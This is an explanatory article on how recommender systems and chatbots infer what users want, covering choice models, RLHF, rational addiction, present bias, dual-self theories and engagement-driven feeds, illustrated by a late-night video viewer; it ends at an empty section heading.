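# Modelling human wellbeing beyond stated and revealed preferences in learning systems

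## How systems learn what people want, and three cases that cause trouble

Modelling human wellbeing in learning systems is the problem of giving software an accurate picture of what is good for its users. A learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Recommender systems, which pick the next posts, videos and songs for a person, are learning systems, and so are chatbots. Both rely on estimates of what their users want, based mostly on what people do and say.

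Wellbeing is what is good for a person in itself, or how well their life goes for them. Much of the time, people choose, ask for, approve of and benefit from the same things, so a system that tracks any one of these will track the others tolerably well. Addiction and weakness of will are the standard exceptions.

### From choices to rewards

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose, from stated preferences, which people report when asked, in a rating, a survey or an instruction. The two often disagree. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford contrasts the music he talks about with the music he plays, and observes that people who say they would pay more for healthy food keep ordering the cheap burger. Economists have tended to trust behaviour over talk, arguing that talk is noisy and behaviour shows what people really want.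 Stafford agrees only in part.

In the theory behind revealed preference, a mathematical function can represent someone's preferences by giving each outcome a number, provided those preferences obey certain axioms (for instance, that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). The hope, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is to infer from choices both what a person prefers and how much they prefer it. Economists call this function a utility function, while machine learning researchers usually call it a reward function. Reward learning estimates it from a person's choices, ratings or comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of feedback can be treated as a choice from a set of options that approximately maximises reward. The options need not be listed. On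 this reading, a user who skips a video has chosen skipping over everything else they could have done at that moment.

"Approximately" needs a definition, since nobody picks their favourite every time. The common choice is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics. It makes the probability of choosing an option c grow exponentially with the option's expected utility:

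P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

U(c) is the utility of the option, and E is the average over the possible outcomes of choosing it. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each option's value by the total over all options gives probabilities that add up to one. β is a number of zero or more that sets how reliably the person picks what is best for them by their own standards.

Suppose a person is choosing between a documentary worth 2 to them and a quiz show worth 1. With β = 1, the options get weights of e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the person picks the documentary with probability 7.39/10.11, or about 73%. With β = 3, the probability rises to about 95%. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option, whatever they want, and as β goes to infinity, the probability that they pick the better option approaches 100%.

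A learning system applies the rule in reverse, searching for the utilities that would make a record of choices likely. With two options, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the gap in utility. So if the person watches the documentary on 73 evenings out of 100, the product of β and the gap is about 1. A β of 1 with a gap of one unit fits this record as well as a β of 2 with a gap of half a unit. Designers therefore have to assume a value for β or estimate it from further evidence.

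*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) reports that setting β too high is particularly harmful to the inferred reward. A system that overestimates how consistently people choose will mistake a whim for a settled preference. Suppose it is comparing two hypotheses, that the person values the documentary one unit more than the quiz show, or one unit less. A single evening with the quiz show favours the second hypothesis by a factor of e^β, which is about 2.7 to 1 if β = 1 and about 148 to 1 if β = 5.

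The same study found that a noisy model with a well-estimated β can approximate many known systematic biases. But for any β above zero, the model ranks the option a person picks more often as the one they want more. It can therefore account for occasional random slips, but not for a mistake that someone makes on most nights of the week. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a version of this objection, arguing that people depart from their best option in regular patterns, which random noise misdescribes.

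### How a feed ranks posts, and how a chatbot learns

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) draws on company posts, academic papers and leaked documents to reconstruct how large feeds work. Automatic filters first remove posts that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough model then narrows the remaining posts, which may number in the millions, to about 500. A slower model scores each of these, and a final step adjusts the order, for example to keep one account from filling the screen.

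The scoring step is where the platform's idea of value sits. Models trained on past behaviour predict how likely this user is to like, comment on or share this post, and the score is a weighted sum of the predictions. The philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, quotes the simplified formula that Thorburn and his co-authors give:

Value = 1·Pr(like) + 3·Pr(comment) + 10·Pr(share) + 4·(expected dwell time) − 6·Pr(fake account) − 7·Pr(low-quality news) − 10·Pr(clickbait)

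Suppose a system scores each post by adding the chance of a like, 3 times the chance of a comment, 10 times the chance of a share, and 4 times the expected dwell time, which is how many minutes the user stays on the post. A flashy clip with a 20% chance of a like, 5% of a comment, 2% of a share and half a minute of expected dwell time scores 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 2.00 = 2.55. A friend's post with chances of 30%, 10% and 1%, and eighteen seconds of expected dwell time, scores 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 1.20 = 1.90, so the clip ranks first. If the system also subtracts 10 times the chance that a post is clickbait, and a classifier puts that chance at 10% for the clip, the clip's score drops to 1.55 and it ranks below the friend's post.

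The weights in the formula are illustrative, but some real ones are public. X, formerly Twitter, released details of its ranking code in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the code then gave a like 0.5 points, a repost about 1, a follow about 4, a reply about 5, and a share by copied link about 20. Platforms revise these numbers as priorities and interfaces change. At some companies, an algorithm searches for the weights that most improve a single overriding measure, such as retention, the rate at which users come back.

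Engagement, meaning recorded use such as clicks, watch time and session length, is only one of the things platforms use to rank posts. They penalise clickbait and fake accounts for other reasons, and Thorburn and colleagues state that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. Platforms can also use stated preferences, gathered through surveys or a button for seeing fewer posts of a kind. Cunningham's *Ranking by engagement* (2023) counts survey answers among the attributes by which a platform can judge a post, but concludes that ranking depends mostly on predicted engagement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) adds a commercial reason for this, which is that short-term clicks and views suit a business that sells advertising, even where stronger signals of long-term value to the user exist.

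Strictly, the formula only predicts actions. Concluding that a user who will watch something also wants to watch it requires an extra assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find this assumption in many research papers on recommendation, which presume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is also the one the user finds most rewarding.

Chatbots rely more on stated preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward function to thousands of these judgements, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly on it. The exponential rule again links scores to judgements, and for pairs it is called the Bradley–Terry model (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). With β = 1, an answer that scores one point above its rival should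 win about 73% of comparisons, as the documentary did. The data record a reader's judgement of a text shortly after reading it. That reader may not be the person the chatbot will later serve, and the judgement comes too early to reflect whether a month of such answers did anyone good.

### The late-night viewer

A viewer opens a video app at 10 p.m., planning to stop at 11, and is still watching at 1 a.m. The app records three hours of watch time but not the plan to stop after one. A model trained on that record will predict more late watching and recommend similar videos.

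Even a few seconds of viewing is ambiguous. Brown imagines a user who scrolls past one video and stops on another for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy such videos and want more of them. Or the second video may have caught their eye even though they had no preference between the two, thought it a waste of time and would rather have watched the first, or would rather have watched neither. They may have been hate-watching, or not watching at all because their spouse had started talking to them. The economist Amartya Sen made the general point in the 1970s, arguing that actions alone are not enough to infer a person's preferences. Brown gives the example of someone lighting a cigarette. An observer cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a deserved reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack.

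Three concepts help explain what might be happening at one o'clock. In addiction, past use has strengthened a person's urge for a substance or activity, and they would find the urge hard to resist if they tried. Weakness of will is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Reflective endorsement is approving of a desire or choice after thinking it over.

Addiction, weakness of will and lack of endorsement are easy to confuse because the best-known example combines all three: an addict who hates the habit, resolves to stop and fails. But a contented smoker who would struggle to quit is also an addict, even though they approve of smoking. Weakness of will doesn't require addiction either, since anyone can occasionally tap "next" on a series while clearly thinking that they should go to bed. It does require that thought or a similar one. A viewer who decided at eleven that the series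 was worth a bad morning has changed their mind, which is not weakness of will. Endorsement can be missing even without a compulsion or a lapse. Brown describes a lawyer who took up her career to please her parents. She goes to work every day and does the job properly, but she does not endorse her desire to do it and would rather be a painter.

| The viewer at one o'clock | Addicted? | Acting against own judgement? | Approves on reflection? |
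|---|---|---|---|
| Tries most nights to stop, fails, and hates it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would struggle to stop, and is glad of the habit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seldom stays up, but tonight keeps tapping while thinking of bed | No | Yes | No |
| Decided at eleven that the series was worth it | No | No | Yes |
| Drifts along with no thought of stopping, and would disown the evening if they considered it | No | No | No |

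The log shows the same two hours for all five viewers. A survey would help with some of them. The first viewer would probably ask the app to show less, and the second would probably ask for more. The last forms an opinion only when asked, and the answer may depend on whether they are asked at one in the morning or over breakfast.

### What would be good for the viewer

Even a complete account of what the viewer chooses, says and endorses does not settle what would do them good. The contented addict may be wrecking their health, and the guilty viewer may be too hard on themselves about an evening that cheered them up. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) point out in *Like It or Not* that research on recommender systems usually overlooks this gap. It describes the systems as estimating preferences and then recommending good items, as though satisfying a preference were the same as benefiting a person.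 They argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have undermined.

Philosophers sort theories of wellbeing into three kinds. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, and many of them count only the desires the person would have if well informed. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not the person cares about them.

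Which of these, if any, should a machine serve? The political philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, set out six things with which designers might align an AI system, each with a reason for looking further down the list:

1. Instructions. The system does what the person tells it to do. King Midas got precisely what he asked for.
2. Expressed intentions. The system does what the person means. But people can intend things out of ignorance or confusion, or intend harm.
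3. Revealed preferences. The system does what the person's behaviour suggests they prefer. People choose things that hurt them, through ignorance, addiction or a steep discounting of the future, and people who have had little learn to want little.
4. Informed preferences. The system does what the person would want if they were rational and had the facts. Designers must then correct the preferences they observe, and a perfectly informed person could still want to harm themselves.
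5. Interest or wellbeing. The system does what is objectively best for the person. Stealing might be in someone's interest, so this cannot settle what the system ought to do once other people come into it.
6. Values. The system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. Someone then has to decide whose definition counts.

Gabriel favours a set of principles that combines several of these, chosen by a procedure that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. For one person alone with a video app, most of the argument is about the third, fourth and fifth entries. The list also leaves out conflicts within a single entry that come from the same person. The late-night viewer, for example, gives two conflicting instructions, first by saying "Stop me at eleven" and then by tapping at half past twelve.

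There are six competing views about what a system should model in such a case. The first is that choices are enough if the system also models the mistakes people make when they choose, so the late hours are evidence of a preference mixed with error. The second divides the viewer into an impulsive self who keeps tapping and a planning self who set the limit. The third is that the system should defer to what the viewer endorses on reflection, including desires about their own desires, such as wishing not to want another video. The fourth is that it should model what a better-informed version of the viewer would want. The fifth is that wellbeing is something other than satisfied preference, and the system should attend to it directly. The sixth is that a system should not aim at a person's good at all.

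## The view that choices are enough if the chooser's mistakes are modelled

A system that relied only on preferences could still serve the late-night viewer better than a feed that counts hours watched, if it accurately modelled the mistakes people make when they choose.

### Preferences over whole lives

One complaint about preferences is that they leave out too much of what matters. Stuart Russell avoids this problem in *Human Compatible* (2019) by defining preferences very broadly. He asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a life they might lead from now on, and saying which life they prefer. A preference in his sense is a ranking of such futures, so it covers anything a person might care about, however distant. Someone comparing a life with many late nights to a life with few, for example, would take into account the tired mornings and the effects of lost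 sleep on their work and friendships.

Russell admits that nobody can watch these films. Real choices are between options that people don't fully understand, and he treats those choices only as indirect evidence of the ranking. He still thinks that preferences need some connection to choice. It would probably be meaningless to say that someone had a preference if it made no difference to anything they did or would do in any situation. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts commands, requests, permissions and even inaction as behaviour that a machine can learn from, so saying "Stop me at eleven" is evidence, as is tapping at half past twelve.

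Such evidence is plentiful. Cameras, keyboards and touch screens record much of what people do, and Russell also points to the world's books, films and broadcasts, which mostly show people doing things and others getting upset about it. Choices also tend to be harder to fake than words. Anyone can say in a survey that they are keen to learn Spanish, but taking an hour of lessons every day requires time and effort. This advantage shrinks for actions that take little effort, such as liking a post, and Russell warns that people often have reasons to behave dishonestly towards a machine that is learning from them.

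When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. An observer who assumed he was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. Stuart Russell proposes modelling how people's preferences lead to their actions, including the effects of limited calculation, strong emotion and lapses of self-control. If an angry parent slaps a child and immediately regrets it, a machine should usually attribute the slap to anger rather than a liking for cruelty. Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about how much of an addict's behaviour is a mistake of this sort.

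### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that addictions, even strong ones, usually result from people looking ahead and maximising utility with stable preferences.

In their model, a person's utility at any moment depends on how much of the addictive good they are consuming (c), how much they are consuming of everything else, and a stock (S) that sums up their past use. Use adds to the stock, which also wears off:

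rate of change of S = c − m·S

Here m is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. The full model also lets people spend money to speed up or slow down the fading. If someone smokes ten cigarettes a day and their stock fades by a tenth each day, the stock will settle at 100, because at that level the ten lost each day equal the ten added.

With a harmful good, a larger stock of past consumption makes the person worse off, so the same amount of smoking satisfies them less than it used to, but it also raises the benefit of one more cigarette. Suppose a day is worth 20 to a non-smoker without a cigarette and 21 with one, while a heavy smoker's day is worth 10 without a cigarette and 16 with one. The heavy smoker is worse off either way, but gains six times as much from smoking one.

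A rational smoker also counts the future harm as part of the price. For past use to increase present use, the growing appeal of the good has to outrun this growing cost. In the simplest version of the model, that happens when

(σ + 2m)·a > b

where σ measures impatience, a is how strongly the stock raises the benefit of further use, and b is how quickly the harm from extra stock mounts. Becker and Murphy define a person as potentially addicted to a good when this holds. Impatience makes the left side larger, so impatient people are more prone to harmful addictions.

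The model makes testable predictions about how smokers respond to prices. A permanent price rise may do little at first, but its effect should grow as smokers cut down and their stocks shrink. An announced rise in next year's price should reduce smoking this year, because a cigarette today is worth less to someone who expects to smoke less later. People who ignored the future would not react until the price went up. Becker and Murphy also point to the decline in smoking after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on its dangers. They cite an estimate that, eleven years later, consumption per person was 34% lower than it would otherwise have been. That is hard to explain if most smokers disregard distant harm.

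They also predict that strong addictions end only when people stop abruptly. Because present and future use reinforce each other, a heavily addicted person does better by continuing at a high level or stopping outright than by tapering off. A rational person who quits accepts a large loss now for a larger gain later. Temporary troubles, such as a stressful year, may also build up enough of a stock to keep someone addicted after the troubles have passed. In *Hysteresis in Addictive Consumption Depends on Time Preferences*, Massin, Nguyen-Van and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of the French population about such shocks and linked the persistence of addictive habits to how people weigh the present against the future.

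Critics complained that an earlier version of the theory portrayed addicts as happy, when real ones are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that events such as bereavement and divorce drive people to addiction, and that these unhappy addicts would be even unhappier if someone stopped them. They consider a smoker who wants to quit but cannot no more unusual than a single person who wants to marry but has been unable to. In their view, both will act when the long-term benefits sufficiently exceed the short-term losses.

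The theory of rational addiction explains misery better than it explains regret. A smoker in the model knows from the start what smoking will do to them. At fifty, they are carrying out a plan they made at twenty, with the same preferences and no unpleasant surprises about smoking itself, so they have no grounds for calling the decision a mistake. Orphanides and Zervos (1995), in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, repaired part of the theory by dropping the assumption of full knowledge. In their model, the addictive good harms some people more than others, and people find out which group they are in only by consuming it. Those who turn out to be vulnerable regret having started, even though the decision was reasonable given what they believed at the time.

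Ignorance cannot explain everyone's behaviour, though. Some smokers know the risks well, resolve every morning to stop, and pay for help to keep that resolution. A rational planner would never pay just to have options removed, since they could decline them.

### Present bias

Present bias is giving extra weight to what happens now, so that plans made earlier are dropped when the moment comes. The usual way to model it, which Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, set out, counts anything that happens now at its full value x, and anything that happens t periods from now as

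β·δᵗ·x

δ is ordinary patience, which shrinks values a little more with each period of delay. β shrinks everything that is not happening now by the same further proportion, and a β below one produces present bias. (Economists happen to use the same letter that stood for reliability of choice in the Boltzmann rule. The two quantities are unrelated.)

Suppose a cigarette gives someone with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 6 units of pleasure when they smoke it and 10 units of harm the next day. A day ahead, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so they value the cigarette at 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2 and plan to refuse it. On the day, the pleasure counts in full and the harm still counts half, so the value is 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1 and they smoke, although they have learned nothing new. With these numbers, anyone whose β is below 0.6 would change their mind in the same way, whereas a person with no present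 bias would value the cigarette at −4 on both days and refuse it.

People with the same bias behave differently depending on whether they foresee it. Economists call people who foresee their bias sophisticated and those who don't naive. A naive smoker expects to refuse tomorrow's cigarette and sees no harm in keeping a pack in the house for guests. A sophisticated smoker expects to smoke it, and would give up as much as 2 units today to make sure there were no cigarettes around. The rational model cannot explain why someone would give up anything to have fewer options.

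Naivety can do a lot of harm even without addiction. Kleinberg and Oren retell a story by the economist George Akerlof, who had a package to send and decided each day to send it the next day. Suppose that sending it takes 10 units of effort, which feel like 20 if he has to make the effort today, and that each day of delay does harm equal to 2 units. Sending the package today then feels like 20 units, while sending it tomorrow feels like 12. The comparison is the same every morning, so he keeps putting it off, and after a month the delay has done 60 units of harm. Kleinberg and Oren also describe someone with β = 0.5 who starts a two-stage project with a reward of 7 at the end. The stages take 1 and 4 units of effort. At the outset, the second stage feels like only 2, so the whole project feels like 3 units of effort for a reward that feels like 3.5. After the first stage, the second feels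 like 4 and the reward still feels like 3.5, so they give up, having wasted 1 unit of effort.

Evidence about smokers fits a mixture of foresight and self-deception. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Köszegi studied months in which American states had passed a cigarette tax but not yet begun to charge it. Smoking fell before the price rose, which supports Becker and Murphy's claim that smokers look ahead. But Gruber and Köszegi also cite strong evidence that smokers underestimate how hard quitting will be and look for devices to help them control themselves. They therefore added present bias to Becker and Murphy's rational addiction model. The original model implies that governments should tax cigarettes only for the harm smokers do to others. With present bias, a tax can also protect smokers from themselves, and the working-paper version puts the ideal tax at least a dollar a pack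 higher.

### Mistakes set off by cues

A present-biased smoker weighs the pleasure of a cigarette against its later harm but gives the harm too little weight. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, propose that addicts sometimes don't weigh the consequences at all. Their model has three premises: addicts' use is often a mistake, past use sensitizes them to cues in their surroundings that trigger the mistake, and they know this and try to manage it.

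According to *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015), an online outline of the paper, addictive substances interfere with the brain's forecasts of pleasure in the near future. A cue, such as the smell of smoke outside a bar, can put a person into a "hot" mode, in which they consume the substance regardless of their preferences. They can want a drug intensely without liking it much. Outside the hot mode, they choose normally. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, accept that addictive consumption is sometimes rational.

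The circumstances of each choice then matter to a system that learns from choices. Suppose a viewer goes on to a second episode on 18 of the 20 nights when it starts automatically, but on only 4 of the 20 nights when they have to press a button. Over all 40 nights they continued 22 times, which looks like a slight preference for continuing. If the automatic start works as a cue, those 20 nights are not evidence of what the viewer wants, and the other 20 suggest that they would rather stop. The figures don't prove that there was a cue, because a present-biased viewer who found the button a nuisance might behave similarly. A video app can at least run the comparison, since it controls whether the next episode starts automatically.

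### Inferring the preference and the mistake together

Economists usually assume a particular kind of mistake and work out what follows. A learning system has to go the other way, from the behaviour to both the mistake and the preference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed how to do this with Bayesian inference, which assigns probabilities to rival explanations and updates them as evidence arrives. Their method has five parts:

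1. The simulated person, or agent, follows the exponential choice rule described earlier, with the reliability parameter now called α.
2. An agent values each step by adding its immediate utility to the utility of whatever the agent expects to do afterwards. Its predictions about its own behaviour therefore affect its plans.
3. An agent may have present bias, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow feels like $55 and loses to $100 today. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44, and beats $100 in 30 days, which feels like $3.23. A naive agent assumes that its future self will share today's valuations, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts the switch.
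4. An agent may have false beliefs. It assigns probabilities to facts it is unsure of, such as whether a shop is open, and revises them when it sees something relevant.
5. The program goes through combinations of utilities, beliefs, type of agent, k and α. It works out how likely each combination makes the observed behaviour, multiplies that by how plausible the combination was beforehand, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

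Suppose somebody's smoking has two possible explanations. They may have no present bias and value a cigarette at +1 whenever they consider it, or they may be the present-biased smoker above, who values it at −2 a day ahead and +1 on the day. If refusing is worth 0 and α = 1, both explanations give a 73% chance of smoking on the day, so watching this person smoke for a month would not favour either. Asking them to choose a day ahead is much more informative, because the unbiased smoker would turn down tomorrow's cigarette 27% of the time and the present-biased one 88% of the time. One refusal favours present bias by about 3.3 to 1, and three refusals favour it by about 35 to 1.

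Evans and colleagues tested their method on a grid of streets containing a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. An agent called Alice heads for the cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. If she had planned to buy donuts, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. Under their model, Alice either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts at close range.

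Beth, who has similar tastes, reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the tempting branch, as a sophisticated agent would. But if the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not have known, she may instead have taken the detour because she wanted noodles, then settled for the cafe.

A further test applied the method to three trips by the same agent, two ending at the donut store and one at the cafe by Beth's roundabout route. The method assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the cafe, because the detour made little sense unless the agent was avoiding temptation. A model without present bias inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise. The method therefore avoids an objection to simpler choice models, which always rank the more frequent choice higher.

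Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same trips. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew the area and had gone to the cafe before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another, 71 people explained one of the two routes in their own words, without being told about the agent's knowledge or habits. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the method ranked the same three explanations highest. Finally, 50 people saw the set of three trips, and 54% of their judgements favoured the cafe, close to the method's 59%.

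The agreement is encouraging but not strong. The margin of error on the 54% runs from 47% to 61%, which includes an even split. The method's 59% depends on the assumed probability of erratic behaviour, and rises if that probability is lower. More fundamentally, the experiments compare the method's results with other people's guesses about an imaginary donut eater, who has no real preferences to check either against. Evans and colleagues name a better standard of comparison and more realistic settings as priorities for further work.

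### What such a system would do for the late-night viewer

For the video app, a researcher using this method would start with several explanations for the late nights and look for evidence to distinguish them. Hours watched would help little, because every explanation predicts them. The viewer's choices at other times of day would help more, as would small changes to the app.

| Possible explanation | Evidence in its favour | What the system could do |
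|---|---|---|
| The viewer values late viewing on balance | Still chooses it when deciding in the afternoon | Carry on recommending |
| Unforeseen present bias | Plans an early night every afternoon, with no precautions | Show how past plans turned out and offer a limit |
| Foreseen present bias | Sets timers or charges the phone in another room | Make the limit harder to undo at night |
| A false belief about the time | Stops soon after seeing a clock | Display the time |
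| A cue | Stops when the next episode does not start by itself | Turn off automatic play |

We can also use these values to estimate how forceful the system would have to be. Suppose another episode has the same values as the cigarette. In the afternoon the episode is worth −2 to the viewer, so they would agree to a limit at eleven that night. At eleven it is worth +1, so they would want to cancel the limit. To deter them, the inconvenience of cancelling has to be only slightly greater than 1 unit. A short wait might be enough, without locking them out of the app.

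The method would struggle with two of the five viewers described earlier. One decided at eleven that the series was worth a bad morning. On a single night, that looks like present bias, and only a longer record could show whether the viewer regularly reverses such decisions or had found an unusually good series. The other keeps watching without making a plan or setting a timer, so the system may find no conflicting choice unless it asks the viewer.

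Even a correct diagnosis of present bias does not determine what the viewer prefers. Evans and colleagues use undiscounted utilities, so they value the extra episode at 6 − 10 = −4 and count watching it as a mistake. Other theorists attribute the two decisions to two selves with different aims, and someone who values living in the moment might take the +1 as the viewer's real preference. Choices alone cannot settle this, because any behaviour provably fits many combinations of preference and bias. The designer has to decide beforehand that the afternoon's valuation, or the undiscounted one, is the viewer's own.

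## The view that a person has an impulsive self and a planning self

Another explanation for the late-night viewer's behaviour is that they have two sets of values at once. An impulsive self wants the next episode, and a planning self wants to be asleep by half past eleven. The viewer's choices reflect a mixture of the two. On this view, a system should estimate both sets of values and serve the planning self.

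### Planners, doers and temptation

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, compared a person to an organisation with one planner and a series of doers, one for each period of life. Each doer decides how much to consume in its own period and cares only about that consumption. If credit were unrestricted, the first doer would borrow against a lifetime's income and spend it all in the first period. The planner cares about the satisfaction of every doer, so it wants to spread spending across periods, but it cannot control spending directly. Shefrin (2025) describes the version of this theory published in 1981 as the first formal economic model of a decision-maker with two systems.

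The planner can restrain the doers by imposing rules, such as a ban on borrowing, or by making them feel guilty, which reduces their enjoyment of what they consume. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who hires someone to approve loans. The owner's judgement may be better than a fixed formula, but an employee might be careless or lazy, so the owner may do better to insist on the formula. The theory explains why Christmas clubs, savings plans that for many years paid no interest, were popular with people who could have opened an ordinary savings account.

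Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, described the conflict without dividing the person in two. Their example is someone who wants a vegetarian lunch when they think about it in the morning but craves a hamburger at lunchtime. Each dish has a commitment utility u, which is how good it would be if it were the only dish available, and a temptation utility t. At lunchtime the person picks the dish with the highest total of u and t. Resisting temptation has a cost, equal to the t of the most tempting dish minus the t of the dish they pick. The value of a menu is therefore

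(highest u + t on the menu) − (highest t on the menu)

Suppose the vegetarian dish has a u of 10 and a t of 0, and the hamburger has 4 for both. A restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish is worth 10. At a restaurant that serves both, the person still orders the vegetarian dish, because its u and t add up to 10 and the hamburger's add up to 8. But resisting the hamburger lowers the lunch's value by 4, to 6. If the hamburger's t were 8, the person would give in and order it, and the lunch would be worth 12 − 8 = 4.

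In both cases, the person would be better off if the hamburger were not on the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer contrast this with an older model by the economist Robert Strotz, in which preferences change over time. In Strotz's model, removing the hamburger helps the morning self at the expense of the lunchtime self, so it isn't a clear improvement. But the two models predict the same behaviour when a person always gives in to temptation.

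A learning system has to recover both sets of values from a record of choices. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) proposes a rule for how people choose. With probability α, the person deliberates and picks the option they rank highest. Otherwise they act on impulse, and pick each option with a probability proportional to its pull. Suppose a viewer deliberates 30% of the time and then always picks a documentary, but on impulse a quiz show has nine times the documentary's pull. They will watch the documentary on 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of evenings. A system using the Boltzmann rule would conclude that they prefer the quiz show. If people do choose this way, their choices from many different menus determine the ranking, the pulls and α.

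### How long people stay

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, apply the idea of two selves to feeds. They compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. In their model, the platform aims only to make its users happy, so any harm it does comes from misreading their behaviour, not from pursuing profit.

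A user in the model watches one item after another. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the planning self, for as long as it wants to keep watching.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time it takes to watch an item.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the planning self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

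A session has two parts. The first lasts until the planning self has had enough. Since this happens with probability 1 − q after each item, the first part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W more than the alternative. From then on, items are worth nothing to the planning self and still cost W each. The user leaves as soon as an item fails to tempt them. They watch at least one extra item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, and these probabilities add up to an average of p/(1 − p) extra items. Putting the two parts together gives

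average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 2 and W = 1. If q = 0.9 and p = 0, the average session is 10 items long and worth 10. If q = 0.8 and p = 5/6, the average session is also 10 items long, but the user wanted only 5 of them. Those 5 items add 5 to the session's value and the other 5 subtract 5, so the session is worth 0. A platform that measures only average session length cannot tell these two feeds apart.

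Now suppose the platform keeps q at 0.8 and gradually makes its items more tempting.

| p | Average session length | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions double in length while their value falls to nothing, and then the user abruptly quits. This happens because the planning self decides whether to open the app, and has a fair idea of how visits usually turn out. It tolerates increasing amounts of wasted time as long as a visit is worth something on balance, and stays away once it is not. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only p varies, the longest sessions always occur at a setting where the user gets no value. Their model would explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

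Temptation can benefit the user if more tempting items are also better. Suppose v = 2 + 0.8p. Increasing p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the average session from 5 items to 6 and raises its value from 5 to 6. Increasing p further lowers the value, which reaches zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions are almost 14 items long. Sessions can also become longer and worse without any temptation. If a platform replaces one clear cooking video with a drawn-out series, q might rise from 0.8 to 0.9 while v falls from 2 to 1.2. With p = 0, sessions would double to 10 items and their value would drop from 5 to 2.

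The platform can find out which kind of feed it has by collecting other evidence. It could ask people how much they had wanted to watch. If they wanted 5 items and watched 10, then p/(1 − p) = 5, so p is 5/6. It could also compare satisfaction after short and long sessions. When q is greater than p, the longest sessions tend to be those that people wanted, so satisfaction eventually rises with length. When p is greater than q, it eventually falls. The platform could also track the number of visitors. Someone with slightly better things to do, so that W = 1.1, would still gain 9 from visiting the first feed above, but would lose 1 from visiting the second and so would stay away from it. A change that lengthens sessions but reduces the number of visitors is therefore a bad sign.

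Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item that is neither tempting nor valuable and does not reduce the user's appetite for more. Suppose one item in ten is such a break. In the second feed, p falls from 5/6 to 0.75, v falls to 1.8 and q rises to 0.82, so the average value of a visit rises from zero to about 1.4. In the first feed, which has no temptation to interrupt, the same breaks reduce the value of a visit from 10 to about 8.9. The number of suggestions involves a similar trade-off. A longer list gives the planning self more to choose from, but if each thumbnail has a 20% chance of tempting the impulsive self, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will.

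Users in this model do not change over time, so watching moreish videos today does not make them more appealing tomorrow. The model therefore covers people who watch more than they planned, but it leaves out the build-up of past use that is central to Becker and Murphy's account of addiction.

### What people watch, and what they would do instead

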